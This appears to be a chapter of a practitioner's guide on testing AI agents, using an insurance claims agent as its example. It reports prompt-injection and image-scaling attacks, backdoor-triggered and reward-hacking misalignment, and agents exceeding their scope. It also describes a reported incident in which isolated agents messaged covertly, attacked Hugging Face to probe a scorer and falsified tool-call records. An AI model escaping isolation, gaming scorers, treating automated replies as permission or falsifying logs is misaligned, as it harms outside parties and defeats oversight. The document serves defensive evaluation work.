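| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, automated attacker | 200 | 13 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
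| Claude Sonnet 5 | Browser tasks | 64 | 30.66% | *BrowseSafe++* |
| GPT-5.5 | Browser tasks | 64 | 65.23% | *BrowseSafe++* |

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why an approver should not compare Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0%. The tests used different attacks, and Anthropic tested its model without extra safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also cautions that Gray Swan's automated attacker trained against Claude models and may therefore be less effective against others. Results can vary with the scoring method too. *INFUSE* (2026), a test across several model families, found average success of 15.4% with a simple rule and 19.6% with an LLM as judge.

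The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter more than the choice of model. In *BrowseSafe++*, only 0.49% of the original attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, compared with 65.23% once the attacker could revise them. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the same model with 949 fixed attacks, and none succeeded. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise an attack success rate of zero for a model that can be compromised on most tasks when attackers revise their attempts.

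A low success rate per attempt can also hide weak spots. In the coding test, only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but about a third of the scenarios had at least one success. If every attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding, about two thirds of the scenarios would have had one. The successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, so a deployer should check whether its own use resembles those.

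Attackers had more success changing an agent's answer than making it take an action. In *BrowseSafe++*, their success rates against Sonnet 5 were 40.57% for changing answers and 7.90% for causing actions. The lower rate for actions is less reassuring in a prompt chain, where a false answer at step 5 may lead to a payment at step 8.

These tests probably overstate the danger to a typical organisation, because the attackers could see the scenario and try many times. Someone attacking the insurer would know less and might attract attention by filing dozens of odd claims. But the owner of a planted shop page could also try many times, because hundreds of claims may lead the agent to the page and the owner can revise its text without contacting the insurer.

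Resistance to prompt injection also varies between models from the same supplier. Professional attackers, given ten attempts per scenario, succeeded in 9 of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios against Sonnet 5 and in 71 against Mythos 5, with no extra safeguards on either model. Caution can make a model less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, perhaps because they resembled a well-known test for prompt injection.

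### Filtering what the model reads and does

A filter is separate software, often another model, that checks incoming text for planted instructions or looks for suspicious tool calls. A deployer can add one without redesigning the agent, but some filters work much better than others. In Anthropic's browser tests of late 2025, with 100 attempts per environment, an older set of safeguards reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced them to 1.4%.

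Filters can work better in combination. In its 2026 browser test, Anthropic filtered incoming text and outgoing actions separately, so an attack had to get past both filters. None succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, compared with 11 when the model had no extra safeguards. The true success rate could still be as high as about 2% of such scenarios.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites OpenAI's admission in December that the problem may never be fully solved. Both claims can be true, because a filter may stop every known attack in one product and fail against a new one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a filter built on a model can itself be manipulated, and that stricter filters produce more false alarms. For the insurer, false alarms would delay honest claims.

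### Separating the reader from the actor

Developers can also design the system so that a deceived model can do little. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so their six design patterns restrict what an agent can do.

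| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results | Developers must foresee every request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the wording of an email | The plan cannot respond to new findings |
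| Map-reduce | A separate model call without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for that document | The task must divide neatly |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model returns | The first model must plan without seeing the material |
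| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program calls the tools | Corrupt the values that the program handles | The program must anticipate what the tools return |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first action but not the reply | The reply may lose relevant details |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assess the loss of usefulness for each of ten applications. They expect a fixed plan to reduce an email assistant's usefulness only slightly, because outside messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. A fixed plan is more restrictive for an assistant that searches and moves files, because the assistant's next command may depend on the result of the last one.

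CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines a program written in advance with a dual LLM. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model plans the work from the user's request alone, while a quarantined model without tools processes outside text. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. The policy might forbid the agent from emailing private data to someone who has no right to read it.

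CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add tool calls to the plan. The text can still influence which planned branch the program follows, and it can supply false values. If the plan is to pay the sum stated in an email, CaMeL doesn't check that the sum is correct.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a test set from 2024, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance when a coordinating agent passed work to specialised ones. On 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, so developers have to document the format of every output in advance.

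Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals for groups of agents. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. In every attack that still succeeded, planted text had crossed from one agent to another as part of an instruction. The researchers then made agents send instructions and outside data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded. On the industrial tasks, this lowered performance by another 3.2 points on average. The tests used no security policies, so they measure how well CaMeL protects the choice of actions, but not how well it protects the data inside them.

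An approver should ask whether a supplier's guarantee covers the whole chain. Eight steps that are each safe on their own can form an unsafe chain if step 8 treats step 7's free text as an instruction.

### Removing access and redesigning the claims agent

Removing a source or a tool is the most certain way to block an attack path, but it also removes the path's legitimate uses. If the insurer replaced web search with a price list from approved retailers, a planted shop page could no longer reach the agent. However, someone would have to maintain the list, and unusual items would need a handler.

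The insurer cannot cut every path. It pays claims on the basis of what customers tell it, so outside information must be able to influence the payment. What it can do is restrict the form in which that information travels:

- Steps 1 to 6 return only fixed fields, such as a date, a sum, an item code or a fraud warning from a set list. Software rejects anything else.
- Step 7 chooses to pay, refuse or pass the claim to a handler, using only those fields.
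- Ordinary code replaces the model at step 8. It copies the bank details without showing them to a model, checks them against the policy record, makes the payment and fills in a standard letter.
- The claims file stores the customer's words separately from the agent's findings, and step 6 reads only the fixed fields from earlier claims.

A planted sentence could still make step 1 report £900 instead of £500. But the customer could do the same by writing £900 in the email, and the insurer already has to detect such false claims. An approver can therefore test each cut by asking whether a planted instruction can still achieve anything that an ordinary lie could not. With web search instead of the price list, the chain would fail this test, because an outsider with no policy could plant text on shop pages that raises the sum on many honest claims.

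The redesign's fixed fields leave out details, such as a customer's unusual explanation for a late claim, and its standard letters can't answer unexpected questions. If one claim in ten did not fit the fields, handlers would receive 50 more claims a day. The insurer could reduce that number by adding a free-text field for explanations, but step 7 would then read outside text again, and the insurer would have to redraw the paths.

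## Testing for emergent behaviour in single agents and groups

An agent can also do harm when no outsider has attacked it and it has read all its material correctly. The claims agent that responds to a loss of £1,400 with two payments of £700 is one example. People call such behaviour emergent, but they use the word for four different things:

- Emergent abilities are skills that small models lack and larger models have.
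- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow task.
- Unrequested actions are steps that an agent takes in pursuit of its task but that nobody asked for or allowed.
- Group behaviour is what several agents do together that no member does when tested alone.

A test for one of these can easily miss the others, so an approver should ask which of them a supplier's tests cover.

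### Abilities that appear as models grow

Wei, Tay and colleagues popularised the term in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic such as three-digit addition, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. On a broad knowledge exam, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion or more did much better.

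Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, its score is about p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 credit for nearly correct sums, its improvement with size looked smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

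Schaeffer and colleagues neither deny that larger models have the abilities nor claim that sudden jumps never happen. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their general prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters to a deployer, since an account number with one wrong digit is useless for making a payment.

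A recent case shows how large such a jump can be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with strong defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A score for partial progress might have shown a smaller gap between the models. Still, a company that took Sol's failure as evidence that its successor would be safe would have been wrong.

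A deployer that changes models should therefore repeat the tests that the old model failed, including tests of skills the job does not need. If the insurer approved its claims agent partly because the model could not write working code, that reason no longer holds if the new model can write it.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Deployers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that this can change the model's behaviour far outside the subject of the examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

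On the eight questions chosen for the main test, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave harmful advice. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure is not a general rate of misbehaviour.

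The researchers also trained a model on similar flawed code, but in these examples the user asked for it for a security class. That model showed almost no misalignment. The flaws alone therefore did not cause the effect, and the apparent intention to deceive the user seems to have mattered. In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. This model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise. A tester who did not know the phrase would probably have approved the model.

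Other groups have reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of code. They found misaligned answers at rates of up to 40%, and saw the effect even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found it in models trained with reinforcement learning as well as in models trained on examples. They largely reversed it by training on a few hundred good examples.

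These experiments used deliberately bad data, but MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a setup closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and in 12% of trials it also tried to sabotage code for safety research, which nobody had trained it to do.

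None of this evidence shows how often fine-tuning on ordinary company records produces such effects. Still, an insurer that fine-tuned its claims agent on old refusal letters, some of them unfair, would have reason to test more than the quality of new letters. It should ask the model the same unrelated questions before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers. It should also ask the supplier what fine-tuning the model had already received.

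### Unrequested actions in pursuit of a task

Even an agent that has had no bad training may go beyond its instructions when it cannot finish a task within them. In September 2026, AISI published results from a simulation that tested for this. Transformer, a news publication about AI, reports that AISI based the simulation on real incidents from that summer and gave the agent a difficult cybersecurity task.

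AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the filters that normally block supply-chain attacks switched off. These attacks tamper with software that other people's systems depend on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The targets were simulated and outside the scope of the task.

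AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target outside that scope. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. Software automatically replied that it should use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

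These rates apply to one difficult task under particular conditions. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical essay, gives a figure of up to 12% for malicious actions by Astra in AISI's tests when it was unclear whether internet access was in scope. An approver who sees these different figures should ask which model version, instructions and definition of an attack were used for each.

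In July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken unrequested actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. The agents took 19 such actions in ten of the test's 122 runs, which covered several models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them. The instructions named the systems the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

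OpenAI nevertheless claims in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. Its evidence includes a simulation based on internal coding tasks. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra took a service's login credential and used it to read staff messages.

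OpenAI's result and AISI's can both be correct. An agent can finish most coding tasks without breaking the limits set on it, so it has little reason to break them, while AISI chose a task where breaking them was useful. How often a deployer's own agent breaks its limits will probably depend on how often it gets stuck.

Suppliers may also train away the particular behaviours already reported. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted by Transformer, finds it discouraging that several misbehaviours fell from high rates in Sol to almost zero in Astra. He suspects that OpenAI suppressed them one at a time without fixing the underlying cause. If he is right, models will do well on tests that repeat last year's incidents, but those results will be of little use in predicting new ones.

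### Behaviour that appears only in groups

Experiments support the claim that some behaviour appears in groups of agents but not when researchers test each member alone. Syed and colleagues make a stronger claim, that groups behave in ways nobody can predict from the individual members, but their survey does not test it.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of agents play a naming game. In each round, the software paired two agents at random, and each picked a name from a short list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each group settled on a single name, even though each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and its instructions did not mention a larger group.

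Some names became the convention far more often than chance would explain, even when agents with no history showed no preference between the names, so the bias came from the interaction. A committed minority that always used a different name could also change the whole group's convention, although the number of agents needed varied widely between models.

Price-setting is closer to what a company might delegate to an agent. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer first tested a GPT-4 agent as the only seller in a simulated market, and it found nearly the most profitable price. They then had two such agents compete. Each had instructions to seek long-run profit and could see past prices, but the agents could not message each other. Prices settled above the competitive level, and a small change in the wording of the instructions affected the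 size of the gap. The agents' written plans included references to avoiding a price war.

Testing one seller for longer would not have revealed this, because an agent needs a competitor to collude with. If several insurers used the same model to set premiums, each insurer's own tests could look fine while customers across the market paid more.

Both experiments used simple repeated games and models that are now old. They show that group effects can arise without any instruction to coordinate, but they don't show how common such effects are in ordinary business systems.

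### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents formed by accident. OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting known software vulnerabilities. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be isolated from the others and from the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's own technical report, also from August, says that the agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code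 repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale.

The agents divided the work, with some assigning tasks to others, and developed conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" for managing shared resources. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own exercise because the results would help the rest. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack took part in it.

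METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped. Some of the behaviour did not need a group. OpenAI found that a single agent, blocked from files it needed, had tried in May to break into the same software service to get internet access.

OpenAI and METR both report that the agents were trying to get passing scores. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers. METR's account fits the details better, because the agents already had the answers, having worked out within hours how the exercise generated them. But in their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer and reject any obtained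 the wrong way.

OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had, so they did not need the attack even to cheat.

Impossible exercises were an important cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%), yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to take part.

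The evidence about the agents' motives comes mostly from their messages and chain-of-thought, but Syed and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached an output. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

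METR agreed with OpenAI to leave some questions out of the investigation, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. On how the behaviour arose, OpenAI found that the research model had earned rewards in training for cheating and for probing its surroundings, and that agents had learned to use improvised ways of communicating. METR did not check this explanation.

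The reports also differ on whether agents altered the records of their actions. At least 96 of the transcripts METR examined, or about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had falsified. All the falsified calls it found were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. It is safer for an organisation that runs its own tests to assume that an agent with enough access can alter its trace. The software that carries out tool calls should therefore keep a separate record that the agent cannot reach.

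### Whether "emergent" only means "untested"

Some critics consider "emergent" a flattering name for behaviour that nobody bothered to test, and the Hugging Face incident is good evidence for their view. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to examine whether the behaviour appeared suddenly in training. OpenAI discovered only after the incident, when it searched old records, that probing of forbidden systems had increased over the course of at least one training run. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and staff who looked into an alert in June decided that the test could continue.

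The same criticism applies to the claims agent's two payments of £700. Anyone who had thought of that case could have written a test for it in an afternoon.

But the objection is weaker for group behaviour. In the pricing experiment, no amount of testing on a single seller would have produced collusion, so the tester needed a different kind of test. The objection also depends on an organisation being able to test everything with enough effort, but an agent that chooses its own steps can meet far more situations than anyone can list.

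Under the definition used here, whether a behaviour is emergent depends on what the tests covered. When a supplier or an internal team calls a failure emergent, the framework should require them to say which tests they ran before the failure and which test would have revealed it. Calling a failure emergent should never be enough to explain it or to excuse the people responsible.

### A procedure for testing whole systems

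Testers cannot list every surprising thing an agent might do, but they can list what it is allowed to do and look for anything else. A deployer can use the following procedure:

1. Write down which actions and changes each task permits.
2. Run the same cases repeatedly from a fresh start.
3. Vary the conditions, especially those that make the task hard to finish within the rules.
4. Run the whole group together, with the shared systems and volume of work it will have in use.
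5. Record how many independent runs took place, and state how often a failure could still occur without having appeared.

For the claims agent, the permitted changes might be one payment, one letter and one entry in the claims file. After each run, ordinary code compares the payment system, outgoing mail and claims file with their state before it started. The code flags a second payment on the same claim, even if both payments are within the limit. It also flags actions the testers did not anticipate, such as a change to another customer's record.

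Testers need to run each test repeatedly because an LLM can respond differently to the same input. If an agent wrongly splits a payment in one run out of 50, a single run has a 98% chance of missing the problem.

The incidents of 2026 suggest which conditions to vary:

| Condition | Why it matters | Possible test of the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | Unsolved exercises dominated the message board in the Hugging Face incident | Remove the customer's policy record |
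| The limits are unclear | AISI's agents on the live internet had incomplete instructions | Ask for quick settlement without saying which records the agent may change |
| Nobody answers a request for permission | GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply as approval | Return a claims handler's out-of-office message |
| The agent has longer to work | Participation in the message board rose with the effort allowed | Raise the maximum number of rounds |
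| The surrounding software changes | OpenAI found that its production setup greatly reduced attacks on infrastructure | Compare the live system prompt with a shorter one |

The last condition can make a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the system prompt and software that customers use. A deployer should therefore test the complete product it will use, because the supplier's results may come from a different setup. It should also test the product with some of the protection removed, since staff may later shorten the prompt or connect the model to other software.

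To test the group, the insurer first needs to find every place where one run can write something that another run can read. Its agents have no message system, but the claims file connects each claim to later ones. A shared mailbox or a folder for temporary files could also connect runs. Testers should run a full day's claims with these connections in place, then repeat them without the connections. If a behaviour appears only in the connected version, the group is the likely cause.

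The comparison also helps testers distinguish new group behaviour from error cascades, in which one agent passes a mistake to the next. Testers can trace the result of a cascade back to a false statement, but there was no such statement in the pricing experiment.

### How much a clean test result proves

Suppose the insurer runs 300 independent claims and finds no unrequested action. The true rate could still be above zero. If an action occurs with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives a simple approximation, known as the rule of three:

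p ≈ 3 / n

If an insurer tests an agent 300 times and sees no unrequested actions, it can be 95% confident that the agent takes such actions in no more than about 1% of runs. At 500 claims a day, that could still mean up to five claims a day with an unrequested action.

| Clean independent runs | Highest rate consistent with the result | What this allows at 500 claims a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5 a day |
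| 1,500 | 0.2% | 1 a day |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1 every 10 days |
| 550,000 | About 0.0005% | About 1 a year |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but an approver who takes "no failures in 300 tests" to mean the behaviour never happens could be badly wrong. Astra's 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks are about one in every 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a tester who made 300 runs would miss the behaviour about 83% of the time, while an insurer with 500 claims a day would see it about every three days.

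If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%, or eight claims a day. If the insurer then corrects the fault, it should restart the count from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system. It should also decide in advance when to stop testing, because a team that stops whenever the results look good will report a bound that is too low. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

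The rule only works if the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the insurer repeats 30 claims ten times each and the behaviour depends on some feature of the claim, it has effectively tested only 30 cases. The bound is then close to 10%, or almost 50 claims a day. The rule also does not cover deliberate attacks.

Independent test runs are much harder to get with groups of agents. If 500 agents share a claims file for one simulated day, they can influence each other, so that day counts as one run for group behaviour. Counting each agent as a separate run would make the evidence look 500 times stronger than it is. To show that a harmful group effect occurs on no more than 1% of days, which is still up to three or four times a year, the insurer would need 300 simulated days without the effect, or 150,000 claims.

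Testing alone will rarely show that a serious harm is unlikely enough. Showing that the claims agent splits payments no more than once a year would take about 550,000 test runs without a split payment. A rule in the payment software that caps the total paid on each claim would prevent payment splitting immediately, and the insurer could check the rule with a few dozen tests. Large test programmes are better kept for harms that no simple rule can block.

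### When a model recognises a test

All these estimates depend on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in use. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra result, because the model may have acted differently after noticing signs of a simulation. OpenAI likewise says that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

Models can be good at noticing when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models records from tests and from real use. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may do better. AISI placed an agent in an isolated test environment and found that it could identify AISI by name and infer who one of the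 human operators was.

Test results can make a model look better behaved than it is if the model recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) changed how much a model's reasoning treated the situation as a test. The model took fewer hidden, forbidden actions when its reasoning recognised a test.

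A model's awareness that it is being tested can make a result look too bad as well as too good, because the model may break rules more freely if nothing seems real. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents knew that they were being scored, and their attempts to defeat the scorer led them to attack a real company. A tester therefore cannot correct for awareness by adding a fixed safety margin in one direction.

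Testers can make the agent less likely to recognise a test by using real past claims, with names changed, and by keeping its ordinary system prompt and tools. They can also search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare the runs that contain them with the rest. This search finds only what the model writes down, so a trace with no such remarks does not prove that the model was unaware of the test.

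A stronger check is to run the agent on live claims while software records its proposed actions without carrying them out. Claims handlers continue to make the decisions. The agent receives the same material with the same timing as it will in use, except that the software has to return invented confirmations for payments and letters. If unrequested actions are much more common on live claims than in the test, the insurer should discard the bound from the test and calculate a new one from the live runs.

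## Testing text, images, audio, screens and code separately and together

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio, video, screen content or code. A deployer has to test each modality its agent uses, and then test the combinations, because tests on typed text show little about how the agent handles photographs or calls.

### How images and sound reach a language model

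A language model calculates with vectors, which are lists of numbers. For text, the software looks up a learned vector for each token. An image goes through an encoder, a separate neural network that divides it into small patches and produces vectors describing them. A projection module converts these vectors into the kind the language model uses, and the converted vectors join those for the text in a single sequence. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, write this sequence as x = [φ(I), τ(U)], where φ(I) represents the image and τ(U) represents the user's text. A typed sentence and a photograph of the same sentence therefore enter the model as different numbers.

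At step 3 of the claims agent, speech-to-text software transcribes the audio, and the model receives only the transcript. Other models have an audio encoder that turns the recording itself into vectors. This keeps features such as tone of voice, as Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) explain in *RedVox*, but it also lets the speaker's voice affect the answer.

Suppliers train models to refuse harmful requests, and much of that training uses typed examples. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, studied why refusal weakens for other inputs. They took harmful typed requests and subtracted the average internal vector of those the model answered from the average of those it refused:

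r = μ(refused) − μ(answered)

The further a request lies along this "refusal direction", r, the more the model tends to refuse it. Images and sound shift the vectors in another direction, g. The larger the shift, the more the refused and answered requests overlap along r. When the researchers subtracted part of the shift (h′ = h − λg, where h is the original vector and λ sets how much is subtracted), the models refused more harmful requests. Subtracting too much made them worse at ordinary tasks. Adjusting the correction for each input cut the rate of harmful answers to image requests from 83.8% to 48.5% on the open model Qwen3-Omni.

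A model can learn to refuse a request and still fail to do so when the request arrives as an image. Missing training data is one reason. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, gave the open model MiniCPM-o 2.6 extra safety training with text alone. Harmful answers to typed requests fell from 15.6% to 5.7%, but harmful answers to requests written inside an image fell only from 62.3% to 40.5%. Training on images paired with text reduced the rate for image requests to 13.6%. An approver should ask a supplier which modalities its safety training covered.

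Researchers disagree about whether the gap will close as models grow. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that images and text carry inherently different information, so a mismatch will remain at any model size. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) found that a model's first layer already represents a concept such as "Jupiter" similarly in text and images, but both papers can be right if the match is only partial.

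### The same request in different forms

Pan and colleagues converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, using text, images, video and speech alone and in combination. They counted harmful answers only when the model had understood the input, because a model that failed to understand the requests would otherwise appear safe.

| Model | Harmful answers, one modality | Two modalities | Sound, text and an image or video |
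|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better than its predecessor on single modalities but much worse on combinations, so a deployer that retested only typed requests after the upgrade would have missed the decline. Google has since released newer models, which may perform differently. Figures from different papers are hard to compare. For example, Guo and colleagues report an average of 54.5% for Qwen3-Omni on the same collection of requests, more than twice that model's highest figure in the table.

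### Photographs

A model can misread a photograph even when nobody is trying to fool it. In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models questions about 1,411 images. Gemini 3 Pro did best, answering 62.4% of the ordinary questions correctly. It scored 38.9% on questions the image could not settle, such as whether a sculpture was metal or wood, because models tended to pick one of the options. An insurer should include blurred and badly framed photographs in its tests and count "cannot tell" as the right answer where a claims handler would say the same.

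*UniSAFE* (2026) warns that a model may examine text inside an image less critically than typed text. Testers can check for this by putting the same instruction in an email and on a handwritten note in a photograph, then comparing the results. They should also attach a plain, irrelevant image to some typed requests, because *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that an attachment can change whether a model refuses a request with the same wording.

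Resizing an image can also change what a model reads in it. Many systems shrink large images before the model receives them, and in 2025 the security company Trail of Bits made images in which an instruction became readable only after shrinking. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes a demonstration in which such an image caused a Google command-line tool to send a user's calendar data to an outside address. A person who checked the original image would have seen nothing wrong, so testers need to inspect the version the model receives.

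Attackers can also control a model by changing an image's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. In *Image Hijacks* (2023), Bailey, Ong and colleagues did this to the early open model LLaVA in over 80% of attempts, but they had access to the model's parameters. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that such images rarely work on models they weren't designed for.

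### Recorded calls

Speech-to-text software makes far more mistakes with some speakers than with others. The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of words replaced, left out or added, divided by the number spoken. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), two large open models had error rates of about 38%, compared with 2–3% on a standard test of read English. The accent may not explain the whole difference, because the recordings also differed in other ways, such as background noise.

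Among the systems in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), the gap was smaller, with error rates 1.5 to 2 times higher for people speaking English as a second language. Background speech harmed performance four to five times as much as music did. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), which is closer to an insurer's calls, covers 14 English accents and found a large gap between the best- and worst-recognized accents, even for models with good averages. Names and numbers are particularly difficult. Most models in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) had error rates above 40% on African names, numbers and spoken financial commands.

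Suppose the insurer's software transcribes a date or sum incorrectly in 3% of calls from 90% of customers, but in 30% of calls from the other 10%, who have less familiar accents. The overall error rate is 5.7%, or about 28 calls a day, and more than half of those calls come from customers with less familiar accents. The agent looks for contradictions at step 6, so it may treat an incorrectly transcribed date as a sign of fraud. The insurer should report errors in dates, sums and names separately for each accent and noise level.

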